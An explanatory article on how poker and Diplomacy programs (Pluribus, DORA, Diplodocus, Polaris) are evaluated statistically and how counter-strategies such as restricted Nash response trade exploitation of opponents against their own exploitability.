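Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25.0, after an adjustment for luck called AIVAT. AIVAT subtracts an estimate of how much the cards and Pluribus's own random choices helped or hurt it in each hand. If Pluribus receives a pair of aces, for example, AIVAT deducts roughly what a pair of aces is worth. The adjustment doesn't change the expected result, but in practice it cuts the standard error to about a third. Without it, the standard error would have been about 75 mbb/g, too large for the result to mean much.

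The p-value was 0.028 in a one-tailed test of whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. Pluribus was therefore probably the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

In a second experiment, one professional played with five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who was in each seat, so they couldn't cooperate against the human. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands and together lost an average of 32.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 14.9 and a p-value of 0.014. Elias lost 40 mbb/g and Ferguson lost 25 mbb/g, and only Elias's loss was statistically significant by itself.

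Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added 5,000 hands by Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker. Loeliger lost 5 mbb/g with a standard error of 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. The three players lost an average of 23 mbb/g.

These results met Brown and Sandholm's goal of beating elite professionals as a group. Neither experiment included weak players or an exploitative program, so the results don't show how much Pluribus would win from weak players or how much more an exploitative program would win.

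### How many hands it takes to learn about an opponent

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for keeping Pluribus's strategy fixed. The first, which they also gave for Libratus, is that a player who exploits others becomes exploitable. The second is that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability.

Poker results vary so much from hand to hand that it takes a very long time to measure a win rate precisely. If the standard deviation of one hand is s, the number of hands needed for a 95% margin of error of m is

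n = (1.96 × s / m)²

If the standard deviation is 6,000 mbb/g, estimating a win rate to within 10 mbb/g at 95% confidence requires (1.96 × 6,000 / 10)², or about 1.4 million hands. The professionals in the Pluribus experiment played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, so at that pace a player would need about 7,700 hours. The actual standard deviation depends on the game and on any correction for luck. Johanson gives about 5,000 mbb/g for heads-up limit hold'em between strong players, and the other figures below follow from Pluribus's standard error.

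| Setting | Standard deviation (mbb/g) | Hands for a margin of 10 mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 5,000 | 960,000 |
| Worked example | 6,000 | 1.4 million |
| Pluribus before the luck adjustment | 7,500 | 2.2 million |
| Pluribus after the luck adjustment | 2,500 | 240,000 |

AIVAT is much less useful for measuring a human's win rate, because it relies on knowing the probabilities behind a player's actions. The professional who played the most in the main experiment won 142 mbb/g over 9,121 hands, but the standard error was 86 mbb/g even after a simpler adjustment for luck.

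The calculation limits how quickly a program can measure a strategy by its results. A program that started bluffing more would need to play hundreds of thousands of hands or more to detect whether its winnings had risen by 10 mbb/g. But it can also track what an opponent does, and some habits show up much sooner than their effect on the score.

Suppose a heads-up opponent has folded to 80 of 100 first-round raises. The 95% margin of error on that 80% rate is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably at least 72%. If the dealer raises to two big blinds, a fold wins one big blind. Even if the dealer gave up whenever the opponent didn't fold, losing two big blinds, each raise would earn an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 big blinds, or 400 mbb. At 72%, it would still earn 160 mbb. A few hundred hands are enough to find this error and begin profiting from it, because the opportunity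 comes up often and everyone can see the opponent fold.

Rare errors are much harder to find. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 hands, a program needs about 100,000 hands to see it 100 times. The opponent's cards also stay hidden whenever someone folds, so the program may not learn whether a bet was a bluff. In Johanson's experiments with limit hold'em, counter-strategies based on fewer than 100,000 observed hands did worse the more they relied on the opponent model.

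The sample-size argument is therefore a strong objection to estimating an opponent's whole strategy from scratch during a match, but a much weaker objection to looking for a few common errors. Later methods can learn from relatively few hands by starting with prior knowledge of how opponents tend to play.

### Diplomacy without messages

Pluribus could ignore the other players' habits partly because poker gives players little opportunity to cooperate. Facebook AI acknowledged that the same approach might fail in other games with several players. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who each command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Players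 usually need one another's support to make progress, even though only one can win outright.

In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns. Researchers have often used the "no-press" version, which allows no messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins, a common scoring system divides the square of each player's supply-centre count by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

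*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, too many to examine, so one neural network proposes plausible combinations and another estimates how well each player would do from the resulting position. On every turn, DORA approximates an equilibrium among the proposed orders and plays it. It then trains both networks on the result. During training, it also makes small changes to promising orders and keeps a new combination if it does better against the other players' current strategies.

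In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But an exploiter, a program trained specifically to beat DORA, won 90.5% of its games against it. The exploiter still won 85.8% when DORA was also allowed to search for new orders during play.

The seven-player game went badly in a different way. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The human-initialised program was trained by a method like DORA's but started from networks trained on human games. Throughout self-play, it kept the human-trained network for proposing orders.

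| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| Second training run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised program | 2.2% |

One DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots, but one SearchBot scored far less against six DORAs. Even two versions of DORA, trained in the same way from different random starting points, did badly against each other. Two equilibrium strategies couldn't produce this pattern in a two-player zero-sum game.

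Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run settles on its own equilibrium, with its own conventions for cooperation. For example, two allies may both want to attack a neighbour, but the attack fails if they disagree about which unit moves and which supports. The scores don't prove that DORA reached an equilibrium, and its networks may also have evaluated positions inaccurately if they never came up in self-play. In either case, DORA's ability to play well with copies of itself did not carry over to other players.

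### A penalty for straying from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept most of DORA's training method but changed how the program chooses moves. They first trained a network to imitate people, using records of human games. They then gave every player in the simulated games two aims, to score well and to stay close to the imitated human play:

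adjusted score of π = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is a player's strategy for the turn, u(π) is its expected score against the other players' strategies, and τ gives the probabilities from the imitation network. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when π equals τ and grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

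If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(action) × exp(expected score of the action / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B's expected score is 2 percentage points higher. With λ at 0.1, the program plays B 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it plays B 45% of the time, and with λ at 0.001, almost always. A large λ produces human-like play that avoids costly errors, while a small λ makes the program play almost entirely for score. When two moves are about equally good, even a small penalty makes the program favour the one that people would expect.

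The resulting program, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1. It calculates what they would do if they thought Diplodocus came from the same mixture, but it plays with λ at 0.0001 itself. On the first turn, it uses larger values for everyone so that its openings look more human. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, using larger penalties in training for Diplodocus-High.

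They tested both versions in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two other programs, DORA and BRBot, also took part. Bakhtin and colleagues had trained BRBot as an approximate best response to the imitation network. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and each of the four programs played 50 games. The people were anonymous and knew that a program was playing, but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. The ranks below are based on Elo, a rating that allows for the strength of the opposition, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

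| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share, while DORA, which uses many of the same methods, scored slightly less than an equal share. The difference is probably not due to chance. The results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, since the highest-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

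### Predicting people and exploiting their errors

Diplodocus learned its model of human play from many people's past games and doesn't adjust it to the individuals it meets, so it isn't an exploitative program in the usual sense. Much of the model's benefit comes from predicting sound moves. Diplodocus needs to know which attack a neighbour is likely to support, or which move the neighbour will read as an offer of alliance. A perfect player would need the same information, because an order to support a move does nothing if the ally makes a different one. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and one observed that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do and didn't allow for players who retaliate out of spite.

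Diplodocus can also profit from predicting errors. It plays with a very small penalty against opponents it expects to be human-like, so its strategy is close to a best response to the play it predicts. It is unclear from the tournament scores how much of its success came from coordinating with people and how much from their mistakes.

BRBot took this further by treating the imitation network as an exact description of its opponents. The network makes some bad moves that people would avoid, and BRBot learned to rely on those mistakes. Diplodocus models people as less likely to make a move the worse it would be for them, so it predicts fewer blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's better results to this difference.

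The tournament gives only weak support for that explanation. BRBot finished 4 points behind Diplodocus-High, but the standard error of the difference is almost 6 points. The gap was much clearer in a larger test against other programs, where Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of 1 point. However, five of the eight programs in that test chose their moves with the same algorithm as Diplodocus, so their play was close to what Diplodocus predicted.

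All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Another admired it but thought its reasons for changing alliances were predictable enough for an opponent to exploit. The tournament was a poor test of this because players did not know which of their opponents was the program and had little chance to study it between games.

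## Polaris: a poker program that switched between strategies

In July 2008 Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, became the first to defeat professionals in what Johanson, one of its developers, calls a meaningful poker match. Unlike Libratus and Pluribus, it adapted to the people it played. It had five complete strategies for heads-up limit hold'em, estimated during the match how much each would win from the current opponent, and switched to the one that seemed best. One strategy approximated an equilibrium, and the developers had designed the other four to be more aggressive.

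An earlier version, which used a single strategy in three of its four matches, had narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007. The later improvement suggests that adapting helped, but luck or better play in general could also explain it.

### Duplicate matches

Both contests used duplicate matches to reduce the effect of luck. Two professionals formed a team and played in separate rooms, each against a copy of Polaris. Both rooms used the same cards with the seats reversed, so the cards dealt to the professional in one room went to Polaris in the other. The team's score was the sum of the two results.

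Polaris won the second match of 2007 by 92.5 big blinds, according to the scores in the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. Phil Laak won 157 big blinds in about 500 hands, but his teammate, Ali Eslami, lost 249.5 playing the same deals with the hands swapped.

According to Johanson, a single hand has a standard deviation of 5,000 mbb/g, and averaging two duplicate hands cuts this to about 1,800. Averaging two unrelated hands would cut it only to about 3,500. Even so, the standard error of a 500-hand duplicate match is 1,800 / √500, or about 80 mbb/g. Luck could easily decide a match, because a team won if it finished more than 25 big blinds ahead, which is only 25 mbb/g over the 1,000 hands in the two rooms.

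### The 2007 match and tilted payoffs

The professionals Laak and Eslami played four matches against Polaris over two days at an AI conference in Vancouver. Polaris used an approximate equilibrium that its developers called Pink in the first and last matches, drawing one and losing the other. Its only win was in the second match, with an aggressive strategy called Orange. In the third, it switched between several strategies and lost, although a software fault limited its learning to hands in which both players showed their cards. The professionals finished 39.5 big blinds ahead overall, or about 10 mbb/g.

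Laak and Eslami found Orange a much harder opponent than Pink, even though Pink used a card abstraction four times larger. The developers had made Orange by "tilting" the game, or changing its payoffs, before running counterfactual regret minimization. The winner of each hand received 7% more than usual, while the loser paid the normal amount.

A bonus for winning makes marginal bets look better. Suppose each player has put 3 big blinds into the pot, and a player with a hopeless hand can give up or bluff by betting 2 more. Giving up loses 3. The bluff wins 3 if the opponent folds and loses 5 if the opponent calls, so bluffing is better than giving up if the opponent folds more than 25% of the time. With the 7% bonus, a successful bluff appears to win 3.21, and the threshold falls to 24.4%. The effect on each decision is small, but it favours aggression throughout the hand.

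The tilted game isn't zero-sum, so the algorithm no longer guarantees an equilibrium. The strategy also pursues winnings that don't exist in real poker, which should make it easier to exploit. When Johanson measured the five strategies that Polaris used in 2008, however, this was not what he found:

| Strategy | Change to the payoffs | Decision points in the abstraction (millions) | Exploitability in real poker (mbb/g) |
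|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | None | 266 | 235.3 |
| Orange | Winner receives 7% more | 266 | 227.5 |
| Peach | Winner receives 7% more if the opponent folds | 266 | 228.3 |
| Red | Loser pays 7% less if both show their cards | 115 | 257.2 |
| Green | As Red, and winner receives 7% less if the opponent folds | 115 | 263.7 |
| Comparison strategy, not used in the match | None | 115 | 266.8 |

Every tilted strategy was slightly less exploitable than the untilted strategy for an abstraction of the same size. Orange and Peach were also less exploitable than Pink, the approximate equilibrium. Johanson then varied the winner's bonus in a smaller abstraction. Exploitability was 267.2 mbb/g with no bonus, 261.2 with a bonus of 4% and 261.4 with 7%. He suggests that tilting may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes, but calls the result surprising and leaves it unexplained.

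Orange therefore did not sacrifice safety for extra profit by playing aggressively, at least in the 2008 version. If Orange did better than Pink against people, it may have been the slightly better strategy.

### Estimating what an unused strategy would have won

Polaris could play only one of its five strategies at a time, and a 500-hand match is much too short to try each in turn and compare the results. Polaris instead used the hands it had already played to estimate what each of the five would have earned. Johanson describes this technique, called imaginary observations. Michael Bowling, the leader of the Alberta group, came up with the idea.

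The imaginary observations technique builds on importance sampling, a standard way of using data from one strategy to evaluate another. Suppose the strategy in use bets a certain hand 20% of the time and an unused strategy would bet it 60% of the time. Each result of that bet then counts three times towards the unused strategy's average. The calculation doesn't require the opponent's strategy, because the opponent's probabilities are the same whichever strategy Polaris uses and cancel out.

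Importance sampling is unreliable when the two strategies differ a lot. If the strategy in use follows some line of play 1% of the time and the unused strategy would follow it 50% of the time, a single lucky hand played that way counts fifty times in the unused strategy's estimate. The data also contain no information about actions that the strategy in use never takes.

Bowling's improvement relies on the fact that opponents can't see Polaris's cards. If Polaris had bet in the same way with different cards, the opponent would also have acted in the same way. One real hand therefore shows what would have happened with every other hand that Polaris could have held:

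estimate for the unused strategy = Σ [payoff with hand h × b(h)] / Σ a(h)

Here a(h) is the probability that the strategy in use would have taken Polaris's actual actions with hand h, and b(h) is the same probability for the unused strategy. Both sums cover all hands Polaris could have held.

For a simple example, suppose Polaris is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. It bets and the opponent calls, so Polaris wins 4 big blinds with the strong hand or loses 4 with the weak one. The strategy in use always bets the strong hand and bets the weak one 20% of the time. A more aggressive strategy would bet the weak hand 60% of the time. The estimates from this hand are

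strategy in use: (4 × 1 − 4 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 2.67

aggressive strategy: (4 × 1 − 4 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.2) = 1.33

These figures are the same whichever cards Polaris held, so the luck of its own cards has little effect on them. Polaris averages them with the estimates from other hands, including those in which it checked. The hands in which it checked count for less because the aggressive strategy checks less often.

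Johanson and his colleagues tested the technique on a million hands that one Alberta program had played against another. They estimated how well the 2007 version of Orange would have done against the same opponent. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for a 1,000-hand match. The luck correction adjusts for how favourable the cards were.

| Method | Error with all cards visible (mbb/g) | Error with folded cards hidden (mbb/g) |
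|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | 669 | 765 |
| With imaginary hands | 272 | 256 |
| With imaginary hands and a luck correction | 100 | 237 |

During a match, an opponent who folds keeps their cards hidden, so the right-hand column applies to Polaris. Most of the final error of 237 mbb/g was a bias of about 200, which more hands would not remove. The bias for another unused strategy was about 100. Errors of this size could easily put two strategies in the wrong order. The five strategies in Polaris may have been easier to compare because they were more alike, so much of the error would affect them all equally. However, Johanson gives no measurements for them.

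### The 2008 match

In 2008, Polaris played seven professionals from StoxPoker, a poker training website. They included Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best heads-up limit player in the world. The teams played two duplicate matches online and four in Las Vegas. Polaris won three, lost two and drew one.

The contest was even closer than that record suggests. Scores in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* show that Hawrilenko and IJay Palansky won the first match by 25.5 big blinds, the smallest margin that counted as a win. Polaris finished the six matches 195 big blinds ahead, or 32.5 mbb/g. Johanson's standard deviations imply a standard error of about 34 mbb/g, so a lead of that size could easily have arisen between equally good players. No match in either year had a statistically significant result on the raw scores.

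Johanson later reanalysed both contests with imaginary observations and a luck correction. By then the researchers knew everyone's cards and which strategy Polaris had used on each hand, so these estimates are unbiased. The standard errors below are calculated from his standard deviations.

| Match | Polaris's strategy | Raw score (mbb/g) | Official winner | Adjusted estimate (mbb/g, ± standard error) |
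|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | Pink | 7 | Draw | 47 ± 27 |
| 2007, second | Orange | 91 | Polaris | 62 ± 28 |
| 2007, third | Several | −82 | Professionals | 32 ± 30 |
| 2007, fourth | Pink | −57 | Professionals | 65 ± 25 |
| 2008, first online | Five, switching | −25 | Professionals | Not available |
| 2008, second online | Five, switching | 120 | Polaris | 63 ± 31 |
| 2008, first live | Five, switching | 5 | Draw | −4 ± 30 |
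| 2008, second live | Five, switching | −50 | Professionals | 32 ± 27 |
| 2008, third live | Five, switching | 56 | Polaris | 88 ± 35 |
| 2008, fourth live | Five, switching | 89 | Polaris | 127 ± 32 |

(A technical error erased the record of which strategies Polaris used in the first online match.)

The estimates favour Polaris in all four matches of 2007 and in four of the five that Johanson could analyse from 2008. Three of the estimates for each year are significant in a one-sided test at the 95% level. Polaris was probably already the better player in 2007 and lost through bad luck.

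### How much the switching helped

Polaris's adjusted estimates average 52 mbb/g for 2007 and 61 for 2008, each with a standard error of about 14. The difference of roughly 10 mbb/g is only half its standard error, so the two contests are little evidence that the switching version won at a higher rate. However, the 2008 professionals were specialists, and the 2007 opponents, Laak and Eslami, were not described that way. If the 2008 opponents were stronger, winning as much against them would be an improvement.

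The adjustment also weakens the case for Orange. Its raw score in 2007 was far better than either of Pink's, but its estimate of 62 mbb/g lies between Pink's 47 and 65. The professionals may have found Orange harder to play against without losing more to it. There is also no sign that they learned to beat Pink. Its estimate was higher in the last match than in the first, even though, according to the University of Alberta, the professionals analysed their play overnight before their comeback on the second day.

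Polaris had also improved in other ways by 2008. *AI Beats Human Poker Champions* (Johnson, 2008) quotes Bowling on two big changes, a much larger model of poker and the ability to learn during a match. Three of the five new strategies used abstractions twice the size of the largest from 2007. The abstractions also discarded some details of earlier rounds so that Polaris could distinguish its current situation more finely. Pink's exploitability was 235 mbb/g, compared with 276 for the 2007 Polaris, so the program would probably have been stronger even without switching strategies.

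Switching could have helped by confusing the professionals, whether or not Polaris chose the right strategy. In the University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008), Bowling says that players who had watched one match could face a completely different strategy in their own. Teammates also had trouble comparing notes, because the two copies of Polaris chose their strategies separately. A program that switched at random might have gained some of the same advantage.

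Players' reactions are weak evidence of how well this worked. The University of Alberta's live blog of the drawn match in Las Vegas reported that Nick Grudzien seemed to have trouble adapting to Polaris's aggression and was reluctantly calling its bets with weak hands. Grudzien lost 42 big blinds, but Johanson's adjusted estimate for Grudzien's side of the match is 59 mbb/g in Grudzien's favour, with a standard error of about 44, so the loss was probably due to the cards.

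Isolating the effect of switching would require comparing Polaris with Pink alone against the same professionals. Imaginary observations could estimate how Pink would have done in the 2008 hands, this time with all the cards visible, but Johanson reports estimates only for Polaris as it actually played. The 2007 versions of Pink and Orange each won more from amateurs online than the switching program did later, though not necessarily from the same people.

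## Restricted Nash response and data biased response: counter-strategies with limited risk

Restricted Nash response targets one opponent while limiting the loss if that opponent turns out to play differently. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes the method. The University of Alberta group that developed it also built Polaris, whose five strategies did not target any particular opponent.

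Peter McCracken and Bowling described the ideal compromise in 2004. A player would decide how much exploitability to accept, then choose the strategy within that limit that earns the most against the opponent model. Such strategies could be computed in practice only for games as small as rock-paper-scissors. Restricted Nash response finds the same strategies by solving a modified game, so it can use fast algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimization.

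### The modified game

The method starts with an opponent model and a number p between 0 and 1. Before each hand, a random draw that only the opponent sees decides how the opponent will play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise, the opponent plays freely and tries to win as much as possible. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game.

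If p is 0, the modified game is the original game and the response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. If p is 1, the response is a best response to the model. Values in between reflect how much the player trusts the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of its hands exactly as the old version did and the rest in some unknown way.

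The free opponent will usually depart from ordinary equilibrium play to punish the player's attempt to exploit the model. Milec and colleagues point out that this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium strategy.

### Why the response is the best for its exploitability

A free opponent always chooses the reply that hurts the player most. In the modified game, a strategy therefore earns the following amount above the value of the original game:

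score = p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability

The restricted Nash response is the strategy with the highest score, where gain is measured against the model. A strategy that gained more against the model and was no more exploitable would have a higher score, which is impossible. So for any p above 0, no strategy that is at least as safe can gain more, provided that the model is right. This is the main theorem in the paper by Johanson and colleagues.

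Under the formula, each extra unit of exploitability must bring at least (1 − p)/p units of extra gain. That minimum is one unit at p = 0.5 and a ninth of a unit at p = 0.9. An equilibrium strategy never scores below zero, so the response can't either, and its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its gain. In practice it is often much lower. In tests on Leduc hold'em, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) found that, at p = 0.5, the exploitability of a version of the method that works during play rarely reached a tenth of its gain.

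### Rock-paper-scissors again

Take the opponent from the first section, who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and suppose that the model describes this exactly. The response depends on p as follows:

| Value of p | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
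| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the modified game, the model forces the opponent to play rock in at least p/2 of all rounds. When p is below 2/3, this is less than a third of the rounds, so the opponent can use the rounds where it can choose freely to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each overall. The player then has nothing to exploit and does best to play the equilibrium strategy.

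At p = 0.8, the model plays rock in 40% of all rounds, paper in 20% and scissors in 20%. In the remaining 20%, the free opponent plays scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. Overall, the opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 26.7% and scissors 33.3%. Rock and paper then each earn the player an average of 0.067 per round, while scissors loses 0.133, so the player drops scissors. If the player plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, paper and scissors are equally good for the free opponent, because the player loses an average of 1/3 per round against either.

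Above 8/9, the free opponent controls too few rounds to make rock worth playing, and the player always chooses paper.

Mixing always-paper with the equilibrium strategy does worse than the restricted Nash response. At an exploitability of 1/3, the mix uses always-paper a third of the time and gains 1/12 per round, half as much. It still plays scissors in two-ninths of the rounds, although scissors loses on average to an opponent who favours rock. In those rounds, the restricted Nash response plays more paper, which beats rock, and more rock, which beats the scissors that a hostile opponent would use against paper.

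At exactly p = 2/3 or p = 8/9, several strategies tie for the highest score, and these cover the exploitabilities between the rows of the table. For example, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.2 can gain at most 0.1.

### Choosing p in larger games

Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, measured the trade-off between gain and exploitability in four small games: a one-card form of poker, a bidding game, a dice game and a pursuit game. They gave the algorithm perfect opponent models. Values of p between 0.5 and 0.8 noticeably increased gain with only a small increase in exploitability. They recommend values above 0.9 only when gain matters much more than exploitability. In every game except the dice game, small changes in p between 0.97 and 1 had a large effect.

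The right value of p also depends on the opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed restricted responses to several flawed players of Leduc hold'em. Against one that called far too often, the response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the maximum gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. Against a player with very mild flaws, there was almost nothing to gain at low exploitability.

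The full best response to that mildly flawed player was exploitable for 3.01 chips per hand, more than any other strategy in the comparison. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, many actions earn almost the same amount. A best response still always chooses the one that earns slightly more, which makes it very predictable for a tiny profit.

Therefore, no single value of p suits every opponent. Johanson recommends deciding how much exploitability is acceptable and trying different values of p until the response comes close to that limit. Computing each response took about three times as long as computing an equilibrium for the same abstraction. In 2007, this meant less than a day for a fairly small abstraction of limit hold'em.

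### Best responses against the wrong opponent

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in heads-up limit hold'em against seven programs. Four were approximate equilibrium programs that the group had built over several years, and a fifth, PsOpti6, was a weaker variant of one of these. The other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts to build exploitative strategies and had very large weaknesses.

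To model each program, the researchers had it play at least a million hands against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. The researchers could see all the cards. For each situation in their abstraction, they counted how often the program folded, called and raised, and used these frequencies as the model. They assumed that the program would call in situations that never came up.

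They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that exploitability within the abstraction was close to 100 mbb/g. The table shows, in mbb/g, each counter-strategy's result against the program it was built for and its worst result against the six other programs and CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy for the same abstraction.

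| Intended opponent | Best response: intended opponent | Best response: worst other result | Restricted response: intended opponent | Restricted response: worst other result | CFR5: same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 | 70 |
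| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 | 17 |

The best responses won by far the most from the two weakest programs, but they did badly against opponents they were not built for. The best response to A60 lost 701 mbb/g to A80, a program Johanson describes as very similar to A60. That is almost as much as a player loses by folding every hand. A60 could lose more than 2,000 mbb/g, yet it beat every best response except the one designed for it.

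The restricted responses gave up much of the best responses' profit against A60 and A80 in exchange for safety. They still won about six or seven times as much from those two programs as CFR5 did, and none lost more than 45 mbb/g to any opponent. Averaged over all eight opponents, they won between 43 and 78 mbb/g, compared with 56 for CFR5 and between −148 and 3 for the best responses.

The limit of 100 mbb/g applied only within the abstraction. Opponents have more ways to attack in the full game, where even Polaris's untargeted strategies were exploitable for more than 200 mbb/g.

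A small error in the model does much less damage. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that a full best response to a slightly wrong model will do only slightly worse than expected. S1399 is a slightly wrong model of S1239, since both came from the same equilibrium computation, stopped at different times. The best response to S1399 still won 75 mbb/g from S1239, about 30% less than the best response built for S1239. With restricted responses, the winnings fell only from 111 to 105 mbb/g. But this argument is little help against an opponent who plays very differently from the model or changes strategy to mislead it.

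Johanson and colleagues also built two teams, one of four best responses and one of four restricted responses. During each 1,000-hand match, an algorithm chose among a team's strategies based on their results. Against two outside programs that neither team had been designed for, the team of restricted responses won more than CFR5 did, and the team of best responses won less. The algorithm had to try every strategy in a team to find which one worked, and unsuitable best responses lost heavily when they were tried.

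### Three problems with models built from data

The theorem guarantees the best gain against the model, but a program has to beat the actual opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, studied this difference using a strategy similar to Orange, the aggressive strategy from the 2007 Polaris match. No strategy within their abstraction could win more than 28 mbb/g from it. They found three problems.

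The first problem was overfitting, or treating chance patterns in the data as real habits. Johanson and Bowling built a model from a million hands of Orange against Probe. As p rose, the responses won more from the model, but eventually did markedly worse against Orange itself. If a player happens to raise in three of the four observed cases of a rare situation, the model puts the probability of a raise at 75%, and a response computed with a high p relies on that figure as much as on one based on 10,000 cases. There is a small hint of the same effect in the earlier experiments, where the restricted response to S1239 won 5 mbb/g more from the real S1239 than the supposed best response did.

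The second problem was too little data. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses less profitable than equilibrium play, because the model relied heavily on the assumption that the opponent would call in unobserved situations. The amount of data needed depended on the opponent. In Johanson's earlier tests of pure best responses, 10,000 hands were enough to beat A80, but it took 600,000 just to break even with S2298.

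The third problem was that results depended on whom the opponent had been playing. A million hands of Orange against itself were useless for building a restricted response, but a million hands against Probe worked. A player facing a copy of itself reaches only some of the possible situations, and a counter-strategy may lead the game into others. For example, PsOpti4 allowed for only three bets per round, although the rules permit four. It never made a fourth bet against itself, so self-play hands could not be used to detect that it ignored the fourth bet when calculating the pot.

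This is a serious limitation in practice. Few real opponents would agree to play a million hands against Probe with their cards exposed.

### Data biased response

Johanson and Bowling's solution, data biased response, replaces the single number p with a separate level of confidence for each situation. When the opponent reaches a situation in the modified game, a new random draw decides whether they must follow the model there:

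opponent's play = c × model + (1 − c) × free play

The confidence c depends on n, the number of times that the opponent has acted in that situation in the data. If n is zero, c is also zero and the opponent plays freely, so the program prepares for the worst instead of assuming a call. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules, each with an upper limit on confidence, P. This table shows c when P is 1:

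| Rule | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step: full confidence after one observation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-step: full confidence after ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear: rises steadily up to ten | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve: P × n / (s + n), with s = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The proof for restricted Nash response relies on a single draw for the whole hand, so it does not apply to data biased response. The advantage of data biased response is that the program uses the model only where there is evidence to support it.

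The curve rule has a precise justification in Bayesian statistics, which combines data with a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. A common choice for the frequencies of a few possible actions is a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding s imaginary observations to the real ones. After n real observations, the estimate weights the observed frequencies by n/(s + n) and the prior by s/(s + n). With P set to 1, the curve rule gives the same weights to the model and to free play, respectively.

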